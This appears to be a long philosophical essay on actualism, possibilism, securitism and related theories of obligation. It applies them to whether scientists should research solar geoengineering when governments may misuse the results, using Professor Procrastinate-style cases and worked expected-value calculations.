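According to securitism, what an agent ought to do depends on the best that their present intentions and attitudes could bring about. A securitist lists the complete courses of action that would follow from the various intentions the agent could form now. The agent ought to follow the best of these courses, and a single act is permissible only if it belongs to a course at least as good as any other on the list.

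The deceitful professor's list contains accepting and writing (10), declining (5) and accepting without writing (0), so he ought to accept and write. The weak-willed professor's list contains only declining (5) and accepting without writing (0), so he ought to decline, and it is false that he ought, as of today, to accept and write. Securitists can therefore keep the conjunction principle, which Jackson and Pargetter had to give up.

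Goldman reached a view of this kind in 1978 by revising the notion of ability. On the earlier account, a person can do a later act if each step towards it would be open to them when they reached that step. Goldman's revision was that they can do the later act only if, were they to want to do it now, they would do it. Goldman thought it pointless for moral principles to assess courses of action that fail this test, because telling agents to follow such a course would be of no practical use to them.

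Applying the older actualism to decisions instead of outward acts is not enough. If the deceitful professor decided to accept, he would decide to accept and cheat, so "deciding to accept" would still be rated as a bad option. The theory has to be applied to the fully specified decision to accept and write.

Portmore's *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011) gave securitism its name and added a restriction on the attitudes that count. Suppose Doug can make sure at two o'clock that he will eat a healthy dinner at six only by irrationally convincing himself that his life depends on it. Portmore denies that Doug is obliged at two o'clock to eat the healthy dinner, because doing so would require an attitude he ought not to have. But a course of action can be open to someone who can't yet intend every step. A new student can't intend to write about an idea she hasn't come across, but she may still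 be able to secure a doctorate by intending to start one.

Philosophers disagree about what to call this view. Vessel (2015), in *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought*, classifies it as actualism because it lets some facts about what an agent would do affect what they ought to do. Portmore told Vessel in correspondence that it was a form of possibilism with a new account of which courses of action are available. The label matters little, since securitists side with possibilists about failures the agent could prevent by intending otherwise now, and with actualists about other failures.

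### Does securitism still excuse vicious people?

Vessel objects that securitism makes morality far more demanding for virtuous people than for vicious ones and overlooks a good deal of vice. Travis Timmerman made a similar objection in 2015 with a case that Timmerman and Cohen adapt in *Moral Obligations*. Gabi has $500. If she still has it tomorrow, she will be able to save three lives with it just by intending to. But she would buy a games console instead, and nothing she could intend today would prevent that. Knowing this, she buys the console today so that she won't have the chance to do wrong tomorrow.

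A securitist has to say that it would be wrong for Gabi to buy the console tomorrow but permissible for her to buy it today. That seems much too lenient. Timmerman and Cohen then add to the case that the three people would die painlessly if she bought it today and in agony if she bought it tomorrow. The securitist must then say that she is obliged to buy it today.

Vessel reports two replies from Portmore, which narrow the objection but don't remove it. The first is that Vessel should compare people who freely and knowingly do right with people who freely and knowingly do wrong, instead of comparing the virtuous with the vicious. Vessel answers that this is roughly what virtuous and vicious people are. The second concerns a professor who sincerely intends to finish the review while knowing that he won't. Vessel doubts that anyone can do this, but Portmore thinks that a sufficiently irrational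 person can.

This second exchange helps securitists more than it may seem to. Most people who neglect their duties never seriously intend to fulfil them, but would if they did intend to. Like the deceitful professor, they have no excuse under securitism. It excuses only people who would fail even if they now had the best intentions, and there are probably fewer of those than the examples suggest.

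Gabi is one of them, however, and her case depends on what it takes for a course of action to be open to someone today. Timmerman and Cohen point out that she would save the three people if she intended today to keep the money and then intended tomorrow to spend it on them. Securitists reply that she can form only the first of these intentions today. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the main ideas behind securitism is that we should hold fixed the parts of our own future that we can't secure, just as we hold fixed the futures of other people. Like Goldman's comparison with the two drivers, this takes for granted that we may hold other people's conduct fixed.

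Actualism also faces a difficulty about blame. Timmerman and Swenson (2019), in *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People*, start from the plausible principle that people are blameless when they do something that is permissible on their evidence, for the right reasons and none of the wrong ones. Tammy, who enjoys torturing animals, has caught a stray cat. If she let it go, she would later recapture it and torture it for ten minutes. Torturing it for five minutes now would satisfy her. Actualists have to say that she ought to torture it now, whether or not their view includes a condition about control. If she does so to avoid doing something worse, the principle implies that she is blameless, even though she could leave the cat alone.

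Timmerman and Swenson nonetheless defend actualism and argue that possibilism has a comparable problem with blame. They note that one reason to reject the principle is that blame may trace back to earlier bad choices. If Tammy made herself cruel, she might deserve blame for the torture even if it is now the least bad thing she can ensure. This is plausible for people who shaped their own characters, but much less so for someone who is cruel through bad luck.

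Securitism also allows what someone ought to do at a given time to change as that time approaches. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of a case from Jacob Ross, Satanists will kidnap Sally, an excellent person, and partly corrupt her. Whatever she intends now, the best she can bring about is that she kills one person in five years. When the day comes, she will be able to avoid killing anyone just by intending to. Portmore's securitism implies that Sally ought, as of now, to kill one person in five years, but that when the time comes she ought to kill nobody. Ross avoids the first verdict by requiring people always to do the best they can at the time. His theory holds fixed only what is not up to them at that moment, so it is never true that Sally ought to kill.

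### Conditional and ranked obligations

Possibilists such as Greenspan and Zimmerman can accept much of what securitists say about the weak-willed professor by treating it as a conditional obligation to decline given that he won't write. In symbols, this is O(not-A | not-W), where A is accepting and W is writing.

Since he won't in fact write, it may look as though he simply ought to decline. Possibilists reject this inference:

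O(not-A | not-W), not-W ⊢ O(not-A)

Suppose a burglar is going to steal one of two paintings. Given that he will steal one, he ought to take the cheaper. If the inference were valid, he would have an unconditional duty to take the cheaper painting merely because he was determined to steal. Vessel's notes cite Zimmerman's complaint that such a rule would make acting morally "ridiculously easy".

According to the notes, the inference would be legitimate if the professor were unable to change the fact that he won't write. It would then follow that he ought to decline. Similarly, suppose that, given that governments will misuse its results, the research group ought not to do the research. The group may have some influence over governments, but so far as it can't change what they will do, it simply ought not to do the research. A possibilist can accept this, because the rule against detaching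 the condition stops people from being excused by failures that are up to them.

In a 1979 paper, Michael McKinsey ranks obligations. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Ben has three buttons. The first kills one person, the second two and the third three. He can easily press none of them, but he presses the third. On McKinsey's theory, he has violated three obligations. His primary obligation was to press nothing. Because he was not going to meet it, he had a secondary obligation to press the first button, and because he was not going to meet that either, he had a tertiary obligation to press the second. He would have violated only two obligations if he had pressed the second button, and none if he had pressed nothing, because the lower obligations arise only when someone is going to fail to meet the higher ones.

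The ranking allows for some wrong acts to be better than others, which a simple division into right and wrong does not. Both professors have a primary obligation to accept and write, and a secondary obligation to decline. But the number of violations is a poor measure of how badly someone acts. If the third button killed a thousand people, Ben would still have violated three obligations. McKinsey also doesn't think that lower obligations matter less. In a passage that Vessel quotes, he holds that it is "just as incumbent" on people to fulfil their secondary obligations as their primary ones. The ranking therefore gives the weak-willed professor two answers of equal standing about what to do this morning.

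Goldman's 1978 theory has only two levels. Securitism determines the primary obligation, and the older step-by-step actualism determines the secondary one. The deceitful professor's primary obligation is therefore to accept and write. If he is going to stay deceitful, his secondary obligation is to decline. The weak-willed professor's primary and secondary obligations are both to decline, and nothing in the theory implies that he ought today to do better than that.

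### A moral "ought" and a practical one

Timmerman and Cohen want to keep both the possibilist's criticism of vicious people and the actualist's advice to them. Their main example makes both seem necessary. Evil Professor Smith has been asked to review a student's paper. She could agree and review it, but if she agreed, she would in fact plagiarise it and murder the student. If she declined, she would plagiarise it and persuade the student to quit philosophy so that nobody found out. It seems wrong to say that Smith has no duty to review the paper just because she is so wicked, but nobody should want her to agree.

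One of their two proposals, Single Obligation Hybridism, separates two senses of "ought". Smith's moral obligation is to follow the best course she could take over time, as possibilists hold, so morally she ought to agree and review the paper. What she has most practical reason to do is limited to what her present intentions can secure. She practically ought to follow the best course if they can secure it, and otherwise to do whatever minimises her wrongdoing. Assuming that no present intention would get the paper reviewed, she practically ought to decline. She is still open to blame if she declines, because she has failed to meet her moral obligation.

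The same division gives a better account of Gabi's case. Morally, she ought to keep the money and save three people. In the version where delay would make their deaths agonising, she practically ought to buy the console today, but she can't claim to have done everything she morally ought to do.

On their other proposal, Dual Obligations Hybridism, agents have two moral obligations. One depends on the character the agent actually has, and the other on the character they would have had if they had always met obligations of the first kind. The two proposals have different implications for someone who comes into existence as an adult, with Smith's character and no past. She has never failed to meet an obligation, so on the dual view neither obligation requires her to review the paper, but on the single-obligation view she ought to review it, like anyone else who could.

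Unlike conditional and ranked obligations, hybrid views make clear which verdict to act on. A sceptic may still say that they only rename the dispute, since their moral "ought" is the possibilist's and their practical "ought" is close to the securitist's. Timmerman and Cohen observe that no possibilist they know of has answered the charge of recommending disaster by denying that the possibilist obligation is meant to guide action. That reply would remove most of the charge's force, but it would then be fair to ask why something that shouldn't guide what people do counts as an obligation and not just as a standard for judging them.

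### Uncertainty about one's own conduct

All these views can be stated for someone who knows what they would do. Real people have to guess, and two proposals treat that guess very differently.

According to Zimmerman's prospective possibilism, an agent ought to take whichever course that they can intentionally carry out has the highest expected value, which may not be the course that would in fact be best. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the professor's review would be worthless even if he wrote it. Accepting and writing then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is more than the 5 for declining, so he ought to accept. If the chance of a worthless review were 60%, the expected value would be 4 and he ought to decline. The chance that he won't write the review doesn't enter the calculation, because writing it is up to him. Zimmerman thus accounts for uncertainty about the world but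 treats the agent's own failings as other possibilists do. For the research group, the chance that governments would misuse its results counts as uncertainty about the world, so it enters the calculation.

The newer proposal also takes the agent's own failings into account. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman (2023) deny that there are any facts about what someone would freely do in the future. They argue that acting freely means settling a question that was open until then. If it were already true today that the professor would not write the review, the answer would be fixed and he would have nothing left to settle. There can still be a definite chance, such as 10%, that he will write it. According to probabilism, people ought to choose the act with the highest expected value from among the earliest free acts open to them, such as decisions.

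The paper illustrates this with Stella, a doctor who can give a patient two injections. Both together would cure him (worth 10), but the first alone would kill him (−10,000). If she gives the first, there is a 10% chance that she will freely give the second. The expected value of starting is therefore:

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10,000) = −8,999

If the patient would survive untreated, doing nothing is worth 0 and Stella ought not to start. If his illness would kill him tomorrow without treatment, doing nothing is worth −9,999 and she ought to start. These are the right answers, and the view has the advantage of taking the size of the stakes into account. A possibilist would say that Stella ought to start in both cases, while an actualist who was certain that she would stop after the first injection would say that she ought not to start in either.

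On the professor's numbers, accepting is worth 10*p*, where *p* is the chance that he writes the review, so he ought to accept only if *p* is above 50%. That chance depends on what he decides. The deceitful professor ought to decide to accept and write if that decision would make him very likely to write. The weak-willed professor ought to decline if he would be unlikely to write even after making that decision.

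Probabilism depends on strong metaphysical assumptions, namely that determinism is false and that the future does not yet exist. Anyone unsure of their own resolve can still use its arithmetic without these assumptions to work out what they ought to do on their evidence. Probabilism also doesn't fully answer the complaint about vicious people. Cohen and Timmerman reply that if Stella really can't give the second injection, she can't be obliged to give both. But someone with a 10% chance of writing a review can write it, and if laziness keeps his chance that low, he escapes a duty that a more conscientious person would have. Cohen and Timmerman accept that probabilism could be combined with a hybrid view, and that a hybrid view would be the most plausible if there were facts about what people would freely do.

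The verdicts on the two professors, using the values 10, 5 and 0, are as follows:

| View | Weak-willed: no decision today would get the review written | Deceitful: deciding today to write it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | Accept | Accept |
| Step-by-step actualism | Decline | Decline |
| Securitism | Decline | Accept |
| Possibilism with conditional obligations | Accept; given that he won't write, decline | Accept; given that he won't write, decline |
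| McKinsey's ranked obligations | Primary: accept and write. Secondary: decline | Primary: accept and write. Secondary: decline |
| Single Obligation Hybridism | Morally, accept; practically, decline | Accept in both senses |
| Prospective possibilism, if only his own conduct is uncertain | Accept | Accept |
| Probabilism | Decline, unless he is more than 50% likely to write | Accept, if deciding to write makes him more than 50% likely to |

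## The case for treating other people's predicted wrongdoing as fixed

Actualists and possibilists disagree about an agent's own future failures, but not about other people's. Possibilists recommend the best series of acts the agent can perform. Another person's act is never part of that series, although it may result from it.

Woodard shows the difference with two diagrams that have the same branches. Smith chooses between A and not-A. If he chooses A, someone then chooses between B and not-B. A followed by B is the best outcome, not-A is second best, and A followed by not-B is the worst. Whoever makes the second choice could choose B but wouldn't. In one diagram that person is Smith himself, and in the other it is someone else, Jones. If the outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, like those of Professor Procrastinate's choices, the two views value Smith's options as follows:

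| Who makes the second choice | Value of A for a possibilist | Value of A for an actualist | Value of not-A for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Jones | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Possibilists therefore tell Smith to choose A when the second choice is his own, but not when it belongs to Jones. Woodard suspects this asymmetry is an accident of how philosophers framed the debate. Zimmerman's appeal to control gives it a better rationale. When the second choice is Smith's, he can bring about B just by doing it, but he can't do B for Jones.

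In a research version of the case, Smith is a researcher who could make solar geoengineering usable, and Jones is a minister who would decide how to use it. Responsible use is worth +10, no research 0 and misuse −20. If the minister would certainly misuse the results, then on both views the research is worth −20 and the researcher should not do it.

Anyone who thinks the researcher should go ahead regardless needs a view that also assumes the best about other people. Woodard's example is rule consequentialism, roughly the view that people ought to follow whichever rules would have the best results if people generally followed them. Those rules might require researchers to develop useful technology and ministers to use it well, in which case the researcher ought to do the research even though the minister won't use it well. But Woodard notes that all the leading versions make some exception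 when the stakes are very high. Even Robert Nozick, who was uncompromising about rights, took the possibility of such exceptions seriously. So a rule consequentialist who thinks the researcher should go ahead when misuse is worth −20 may well think otherwise when it is worth −20,000.

### The argument and its premises

The argument against doing the research has five premises:

1. The minister could use the results well.
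2. The minister would misuse them.
3. Misuse would be worse than having no research.
4. The researcher can't control what the minister would do.
5. When people can't control how someone else would respond to an act of theirs, they should take that response as given in deciding whether to do it.

If all five are true, and nothing else counts in favour of the research, the researcher ought not to do it.

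Being sure that no minister will ever use the technique responsibly is a bad reason to doubt the first premise, because it doesn't show that no minister is able to. The political philosopher Estlund (2014) points out in *Utopophobia* that an act doesn't become more difficult as it becomes less likely. There is almost no chance that he will dance like a chicken during a lecture, but he could easily do it.

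A harder case is someone who can't bring themselves to act well. On Estlund's account, people can do whatever they would tend to succeed at if they tried and didn't give up, so a minister who is too selfish to try is still able to use the results well. Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, replies that this account implies, against Estlund's wishes, that someone who tries in good faith to overcome a lack of motivation and fails may really be unable to do what is required.

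The researcher doesn't have to settle this. If Wiens is right about a particular minister, the minister may not be acting wrongly, but the results will still do harm and the researcher still has the same reason to hold back. The conclusion would therefore follow without the first premise, which makes the case one of predicted *wrongdoing* and so makes it seem odd to let the prediction decide what the researcher should do.

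The second premise is a forecast, and it has to be fairly specific, because what people should do depends on how others will misbehave, not just on whether they will. Clark imagines ten people who need to build a dam before a flood, five of whom won't help. If those five will just drink coffee, the others should work harder and build it without them. If the five will steal the materials at night and break down each finished section, the others may do better to give up on the dam and prepare for the flood individually.

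Clark also considers the philosopher Mark Budolfson's proposal to assume that nations act only in the interests of their current citizens. Clark thinks this is inaccurate, since leaders are often corrupt and it isn't clear that a state has a single interest. It would be better to assume that powerful people and organisations will keep advancing what they take to be their own interests. This seems more realistic but supports fewer predictions. A minister might expect to win the next election by supporting responsible use or by promising voters cheap fuel. The second premise needs evidence about which is more likely, and general cynicism about politicians doesn't provide it.

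Nobody will have enough evidence to be certain. Let *p* be the probability that the minister would use the results responsibly. The expected value of the research is then:

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20

This is positive only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. At 60% the research has an expected value of −2, so a researcher who thinks the minister will probably behave well should still hold back. At 80% it has an expected value of +4. More generally, if responsible use would do good worth *g* and misuse would do harm worth *h*, the chance of responsible use has to exceed *h*/(*g* + *h*). If misuse were worth −5 instead of −20, a chance of just over one-third would be enough. If it were worth −40, the chance would have to exceed 80%. So the researcher needs to know how bad misuse would be as well as how likely it is.

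That makes the third premise important, but it is easy to test against the wrong alternative. A researcher can't make governments cut emissions quickly by declining to do the research, so it isn't enough that misused research is obviously worse than rapid cuts. Clark compares two futures that seem closer to the real options. In one, scientists agree not to do the research. Fossil fuel interests still slow the energy transition, warming goes beyond 1.5°C and probably much further, and nobody has a way to relieve the effects in the short term. In the other, research continues and people misuse it. Emissions fall even more slowly, rich countries set the global temperature to suit their own economies, and the risks of conflict and termination shock rise.

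Clark doesn't say which future is worse, and adds that consequences may not be all that matters. But Clark objects to the common inference from "this research would lead to wrongdoing" to "nobody should do this research". Treating the minister's conduct as fixed doesn't by itself favour caution. If even misused geoengineering would leave people better off than unrelieved warming, at +2 for instance, a researcher who is certain of misuse has a reason to go ahead.

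In Clark's first future, scientists give up the research together. One researcher's refusal may achieve much less. Suppose misuse is certain once anyone has the results, and there is a 90% chance that another group would produce them if this researcher didn't. Refusing is then worth −18, compared with −20 for going ahead. Researchers who treat the minister's conduct as fixed can't consistently ignore what their colleagues would do, even though "someone else will do it anyway" has a bad reputation because people who sell weapons or drugs can say the same. They can point out that the forecast about their colleagues may be wrong, or that there are reasons not to take part in something harmful even if it would happen anyway.

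The fourth premise is rarely true without qualification. Researchers can't make a minister's decisions, but they can often influence them by choosing what to study, whom to work for and what to say in public. Rules for governing the technology, which are deliberately left out of Clark's two futures, might change what powerful people see as in their interests. Suppose a full programme has a 50% chance of leading to responsible use, and a programme that begins only after governments have agreed on such rules has a 75% chance. On the same values for use and misuse, the first is worth −5 and the second +2.5. The researcher should take as given how the minister would respond to each option, and those responses may differ a good deal.

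### Why someone else's failure can change what one ought to do

The fifth premise is the moral one. Goldman's comparison with the two drivers and the securitists' comparison between our own futures and other people's both relied on it. Enoch (2018) argues for it in *Against Utopianism*. If you tell someone that they ought to save a drowning child, the reply "I can't" may show that you are wrong, but "I'm not going to" gives you no reason to change your mind. Enoch concludes that, special cases aside, a person's expected failure to do something is irrelevant to whether that same person ought to do it.

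A person's predicted wrongdoing can be very relevant to what somebody else ought to do. Enoch gives Professor Procrastinate an assistant who decides which invitations to accept. He thinks the professor ought to accept and write on time, but the assistant, who knows the professor will probably put off the writing, ought to decline. The professor's character and the effects on the journal are the same whoever decides. Someone who accepts the possibilist's verdict about the professor can therefore still tell the assistant to act on what the professor will probably do.

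Enoch's other main example is a child drowning in a swimming pool. If you are a decent swimmer and could save the child without serious risk, you ought to jump in. If a lifeguard is on duty, perhaps you don't have to, but you do if you know that the lifeguard won't jump. It makes no difference whether the lifeguard's failure is wrong. Enoch thinks it would be inappropriate for a bystander who knows that no one else will help to pause and ask whether the lifeguard is violating a moral duty, because all that matters is that the child needs help and won't get it from anyone else.

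Enoch calls the general principle "Merely Circumstances". In deciding how to act, we should treat what third parties are going to do like any other fact about the situation, and whether they would be acting wrongly doesn't matter in itself. Suppose the research would have a value of −20 because of an unavoidable chemical reaction in the stratosphere. Nobody would think that the researcher ought to go ahead. According to Enoch's principle, the same is true if the harm would come about through a minister's choice, although this may make a great difference to who deserves the blame.

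Enoch has good reason to limit the principle to third parties. What self-defence permits may depend on whether the attack is wrong, and whether the state may punish people may depend on whether they did wrong. In a borderline case, whether a shop owner may dismiss an employee who puts customers off may depend on whether the customers want better service or are racists. The minister is a third party when the researcher is thinking about the people whom misuse would harm. But if the researcher works for the minister and is thinking of hiding results from them, the minister is the person the researcher is acting towards, and Enoch's principle doesn't settle whether hiding the results is permissible.

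Liam Murphy rejects the principle for duties to help people in need. He argues that nobody has to give more to famine relief than they would if everyone gave their share, because it is unfair to make some people make up for what others fail to give. Enoch replies that a person in desperate need has a claim on each of us as well as on the group. Even if Murphy is right, his argument isn't much of an objection to holding back from research. It is a stronger objection to the opposite suggestion, that researchers must develop geoengineering to make up for governments' failure to cut emissions.

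Enoch also accepts that the wrongness of what other people do can matter indirectly. If we always adapt to bad behaviour, we may get more of it. Geoffrey Brennan and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, two critics of Estlund, raise this problem using the example of the editor who needs a reviewer. She knows what Procrastinate is like. She could invite him anyway or turn to the next person on her list, Professor Prompt. Choosing Prompt gets the paper reviewed but might let Procrastinate escape blame. Inviting Procrastinate would make his failure more obvious, and the editor has to take that into account.

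On the values used earlier, inviting Procrastinate is worth 0 and inviting Prompt is worth about 5. If one embarrassing failure would permanently cure Procrastinate, inviting him might be worth losing a review. If twenty years of such failures haven't changed him, it probably isn't. In both cases, the editor is still predicting what would actually happen, but over a longer period.

### Accommodating a failure without excusing it

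The editor who turns to Prompt doesn't have to be complacent about Procrastinate. As Brennan and Sayre-McCord note, she may well be frustrated and disgusted by his slackness. People use "expect" for both predictions and demands, which makes the two easy to confuse. The editor can still expect Procrastinate to write the review, in the sense of demanding it of him, even though she doesn't predict that he would.

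Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, explains how a demand can still apply to someone who is predicted not to meet it. Some requirements make no allowance for wrongdoing, such as the requirement that Procrastinate accept and write the review. Others are concessive, meaning they apply only because someone will act wrongly, such as his conditional obligation to decline given that he won't write. That obligation would disappear if he were going to write, while the requirement to accept and write applies whatever he does, and in this sense concessive requirements are secondary.

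Estlund applies the same idea to whole societies. Justice might require a society to build certain institutions and comply with them, but perhaps the society shouldn't build them if people wouldn't comply. Solar geoengineering may be a similar case. Perhaps the world ought to develop the technique and cut emissions quickly, but ought not to develop it given that the cuts won't happen.

Enoch objects that this treats many agents as one. Our own likely failure doesn't excuse us when we ask what "we" should do, but a government's likely failure is part of the situation when we ask what a researcher should do. Enoch therefore doesn't regard the bystander's duty to save the child as concessive, because it isn't a second-best option for someone who has failed to do their own duty. Estlund uses the term more broadly, for requirements that respond to various kinds of wrongdoing. The cases differ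 in a way that matters more than the term, because Procrastinate still fails to do something he was required to do when he declines, while a researcher who holds back because of the minister need not have failed at anything.

The same ambiguity affects a question that the paper *Geoengineering* describes as paradoxical: what should we do, ethically speaking, given that we haven't done what we should and will continue not to? The question is paradoxical if "we" refers to the same people throughout, because they could start doing what they should. It is much less paradoxical if researchers are asking how to respond to governments' failure to do what they should.

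None of this excuses the minister. Estlund imagines Messy Bill, who dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to bring himself to take it to the kerb. Bill is still required to stop, even if Nina and Kim, or everyone on Earth, are just as selfish. Likewise, a minister can't defend misusing the research by saying that any other minister would have done so. Bill's neighbours can plan around his conduct by putting up a fence to keep his rubbish out, without giving him permission to dump it.

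Enoch's speed limit example works the same way. Suppose the best speed for traffic is 110 kilometres an hour, but people tend to drive about 10% over whatever the limit is. It may then be better to set the limit at 100. The legislators have taken the speeding into account, and the drivers who do 110 are still breaking the law.

In *Replies to critics*, Estlund (2020) gives the more serious example of a society whose institutions are exactly the ones it should have, given that vicious racism is widespread and impossible to remove. If justice were only a matter of responding well to how people will behave, that society's basic institutions would be fully just. Estlund finds this hard to believe, because something is still badly wrong even if the institutions are the best response available.

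If the researcher withholds the results, the minister never misuses them, so there is no misuse to condemn. But the minister is still open to criticism for being so ready to misuse the results that the researcher had good reason to withhold them. And if governments are also cutting emissions too slowly, that is an actual failure, whatever the researcher does.

The argument also can't be used by the people whose wrongdoing it takes as given. Clark's example is a fossil fuel executive, who can't plan around the prediction that fossil fuel executives will go on acting wrongly, because she is one of the people who make it true. Clark warns well-educated and relatively powerful readers against the same mistake. A scientist who advises the minister, or helps to decide which projects the government funds, has some share in what the government does. Enoch calls such agents "entangled" and doesn't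 think there is a general formula for what they ought to do. They have to separate what they ought to do as individuals from what they ought to do as members of a group, and then weigh the two.

### A scientist who would stay silent

The dispute between actualists and possibilists does bear on researchers when their own later conduct affects what happens. Suppose a scientist knows that, if she publishes her results, the minister will tell the public that they make emission cuts less urgent. She could correct this in public, and if she did, the minister would back down and use the results responsibly. But she would stay silent, because she dislikes controversy and wants the ministry to renew her grant. Her options have the same structure as the professor's:

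| What the scientist does | What the minister does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes and corrects the minister | Uses the results responsibly | +10 |
| Doesn't publish | Has no results to use | 0 |
| Publishes and stays silent | Misuses the results | −20 |

Actualists and possibilists both take the minister's responses as given, but only actualists also take the researcher's own silence as given. Possibilists therefore say that she ought to publish, and actualists say that she ought not to. Securitists say that whether she ought to publish depends on whether any intention she could form now would lead her to speak up.

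If a correction had only an 80% chance of working, publishing and speaking up would have an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A prospective possibilist counts the chance that the minister would ignore the researcher but not the chance that the researcher would lose her nerve, and so would still tell her to publish. If the chance were only 60%, the expected value would be −2 and the same possibilist would tell her not to publish.

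Someone who counts both chances will be more cautious. Let *s* be the probability that she speaks up, and keep the 80% chance that a correction would work. Publishing then has an expected value of:

4*s* − 20(1 − *s*) = 24*s* − 20

This is positive only if she is more than about 83% likely to speak up. Few people who know they dislike controversy could honestly be that confident.

She may have a better option, which is to write the correction now and give it to a colleague to release if the minister misrepresents her work. If this would work as well as speaking up herself, an actualist would say that she ought to publish and make the arrangement. A possibilist would allow the arrangement but wouldn't require it, since publishing and speaking up in person would be just as good. As in the case of Apathetic Andy, the possibilist is more lenient than the actualist about a precaution that the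 agent needs only because of her own faults.

Whether her silence would be a fault depends on how badly speaking up would affect her. Doggett (2022), in *Letting others do wrong*, holds that it is sometimes, but not always, permissible to let other people do wrong. Perhaps she may stay silent if a correction would end her career, but it is much harder to see why she may if it would only mean an unpleasant week, especially since her own results made the misuse possible.

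In that case she can't defend her decision not to publish just by pointing to the minister's conduct. A colleague whose corrections would have no effect could honestly say that the minister's conduct was outside their control. The scientist would have to add that she could have prevented the misuse but wasn't going to.

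## The case for planning around other people's best conduct

A researcher who withholds her results because a minister would misuse them may still feel that her reasoning leaves something out. She could supply the results and the minister could use them well, and everyone would then be better off. Possibilists don't ask her to act on this thought because, like actualists, they take other people's responses as given. But someone might extend the possibilist's attitude and say that she ought to do her part in the best thing she and the minister could do together.

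### Two surgeons who go golfing

Estlund describes a patient who will die painlessly unless two doctors operate. Slice would have to cut and Patch to stitch. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Each doctor will go golfing whatever the other does. Surely Slice shouldn't cut, since nobody would close the wound, and Patch shouldn't stitch, since there would be no wound to close. But the patient dies while two doctors who could easily have saved him play golf, and he seems to have a complaint.

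Three plausible claims conflict here. Leaving the patient to die is wrong, nothing is wrong unless some agent had an obligation to act differently, and neither doctor had such an obligation. Estlund gives up the second. He thinks morality can require a combination of acts by different people without placing either of them under an obligation, and he calls this a plural requirement. It is a plural requirement that Slice cuts and Patch stitches if and only if:

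1. if Slice cuts, Patch has an obligation to stitch;
2. if Patch stitches, Slice has an obligation to cut;
3. it ought to be the case that Slice cuts and Patch stitches.

The first two conditions can hold while both doctors are golfing. Estlund adds the third because the doctors' acts ought to have taken place.

Mellor and Shea argue in *What Are We to Do* that the requirement applies to the two doctors together, which answers the objection that nobody can act on a requirement that applies to nobody. They compare this to weight, since Kim and Paul can together weigh more than Mark although neither does alone. The doctors would save the patient if both intended to do their parts, and both can intend this, so operating is the best option the pair has. Cutting is still Slice's worst option, because Patch wouldn't stitch.

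Mellor and Shea also describe a case that goes the other way. Amy and Brad's grandmother, who has dementia, can have visitors next Saturday, but two visitors would upset her more than none. Both grandchildren have booked a day at a spa. Since Brad won't visit, Amy ought to, and since Amy won't, Brad ought to, but it is false that they ought to both visit. Two laboratories would be in the same position if one outdoor test would be useful but two would ruin each other's measurements.

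### Whiff and Poof

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, uses a simpler case to show how people can each do their best while doing badly as a pair. Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The outcomes have these values:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, so they get 6. Neither could have done better by pushing alone, because that would have been worth 0. So each has done what act utilitarianism, the utilitarian rule applied to each person's own acts, requires, even though they would have got 10 if both had pushed.

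It seems obvious that both should push. Regan agrees, but denies that act utilitarianism explains why. If Poof doesn't push, act utilitarianism implies that Whiff ought not to push either, in the fact-relative sense of "ought", however reasonable it was for him to expect Poof to push. In the evidence-relative sense, Whiff ought to push if he thinks the chance *q* that Poof will push is above 37.5%, because that is when 10*q* exceeds 6(1 − *q*). A fairly modest amount of trust would be enough. But as *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post on the book, points out, knowing that the other person is a perfect act utilitarian doesn't provide it, because if two act utilitarians each expect the other not to push, neither will.

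Regan thinks utilitarians are torn between two convictions. One is that each person should do the best they can given their circumstances, including what other people do. The other is that a group should do the best it can together. A theory that required everyone to do their part in the best collective plan would respect the second conviction, but it would require Whiff to push his button even if Poof did nothing.

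Under Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, each person first works out who else is willing and able to co-operate, then does their part in the best plan for that group, taking the behaviour of everyone outside it as given. If Whiff and Poof are both willing, both push. If Poof isn't, Whiff doesn't push, and they get 6 instead of 0. One reader of the blog post objected that if the button worked only for a moment, people who stopped to identify willing partners would always miss it. This is a fair objection to requiring a procedure, but it is less of a worry for decisions that take years.

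This is good advice for scientists. Those who would work on solar geoengineering only under agreed rules could look for one another and for any governments willing to accept the rules, then carry out the best plan for everyone who had joined. But the advice doesn't extend to planning around the best conduct of a government that refuses, because Regan, like Enoch, treats that government's behaviour as part of the circumstances.

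The structure of the case matters too. Dietz (2016), in *What We Together Ought to Do*, gives a version in which two industrialists could each release a chemical into the atmosphere. If both do so, they reverse global warming. If neither does, warming kills millions. If only one does, the result is far worse than the warming. Each industrialist does best by matching the other, as Whiff and Poof do. Scientists and governments are in a different position. Keep the earlier invented values for responsible use, misuse and no research, and suppose that rapid emission cuts without any research would be worth 6:

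| | Governments cut emissions and use any results well | Governments delay and misuse any results |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists do the research | 10 | −20 |
| Scientists don't do the research | 6 | 0 |

The scientists do best by matching the governments, but governments do better by behaving well whatever the scientists do. If the scientists hold back and governments delay, the value is 0, and governments alone could have raised it to 6. An act utilitarian can therefore explain what governments did wrong without appealing to a group duty. Slice and Patch are puzzling because each has a good answer to the charge of letting the patient die, whereas governments that fail to cut emissions have no such answer.

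### From "we ought" to "scientists ought"

Suppose it is true that we ought to research solar geoengineering and cut emissions. Does it follow that scientists ought to do the research?

The conjunction principle doesn't show that scientists ought to do the research whenever we ought to research and cut emissions. The principle is about one agent who ought to do two things, and here the subject changes from "we" to "scientists". Someone who accepts it for Professor Procrastinate can consistently deny that Slice ought to cut. If "We ought to research and cut emissions" means that scientists ought to do the research and governments ought to make the cuts, the conclusion follows, but only because the premise already contains it. If it means that research together with cuts is the best option for all of them jointly, it leaves open what scientists should do if the cuts won't happen.

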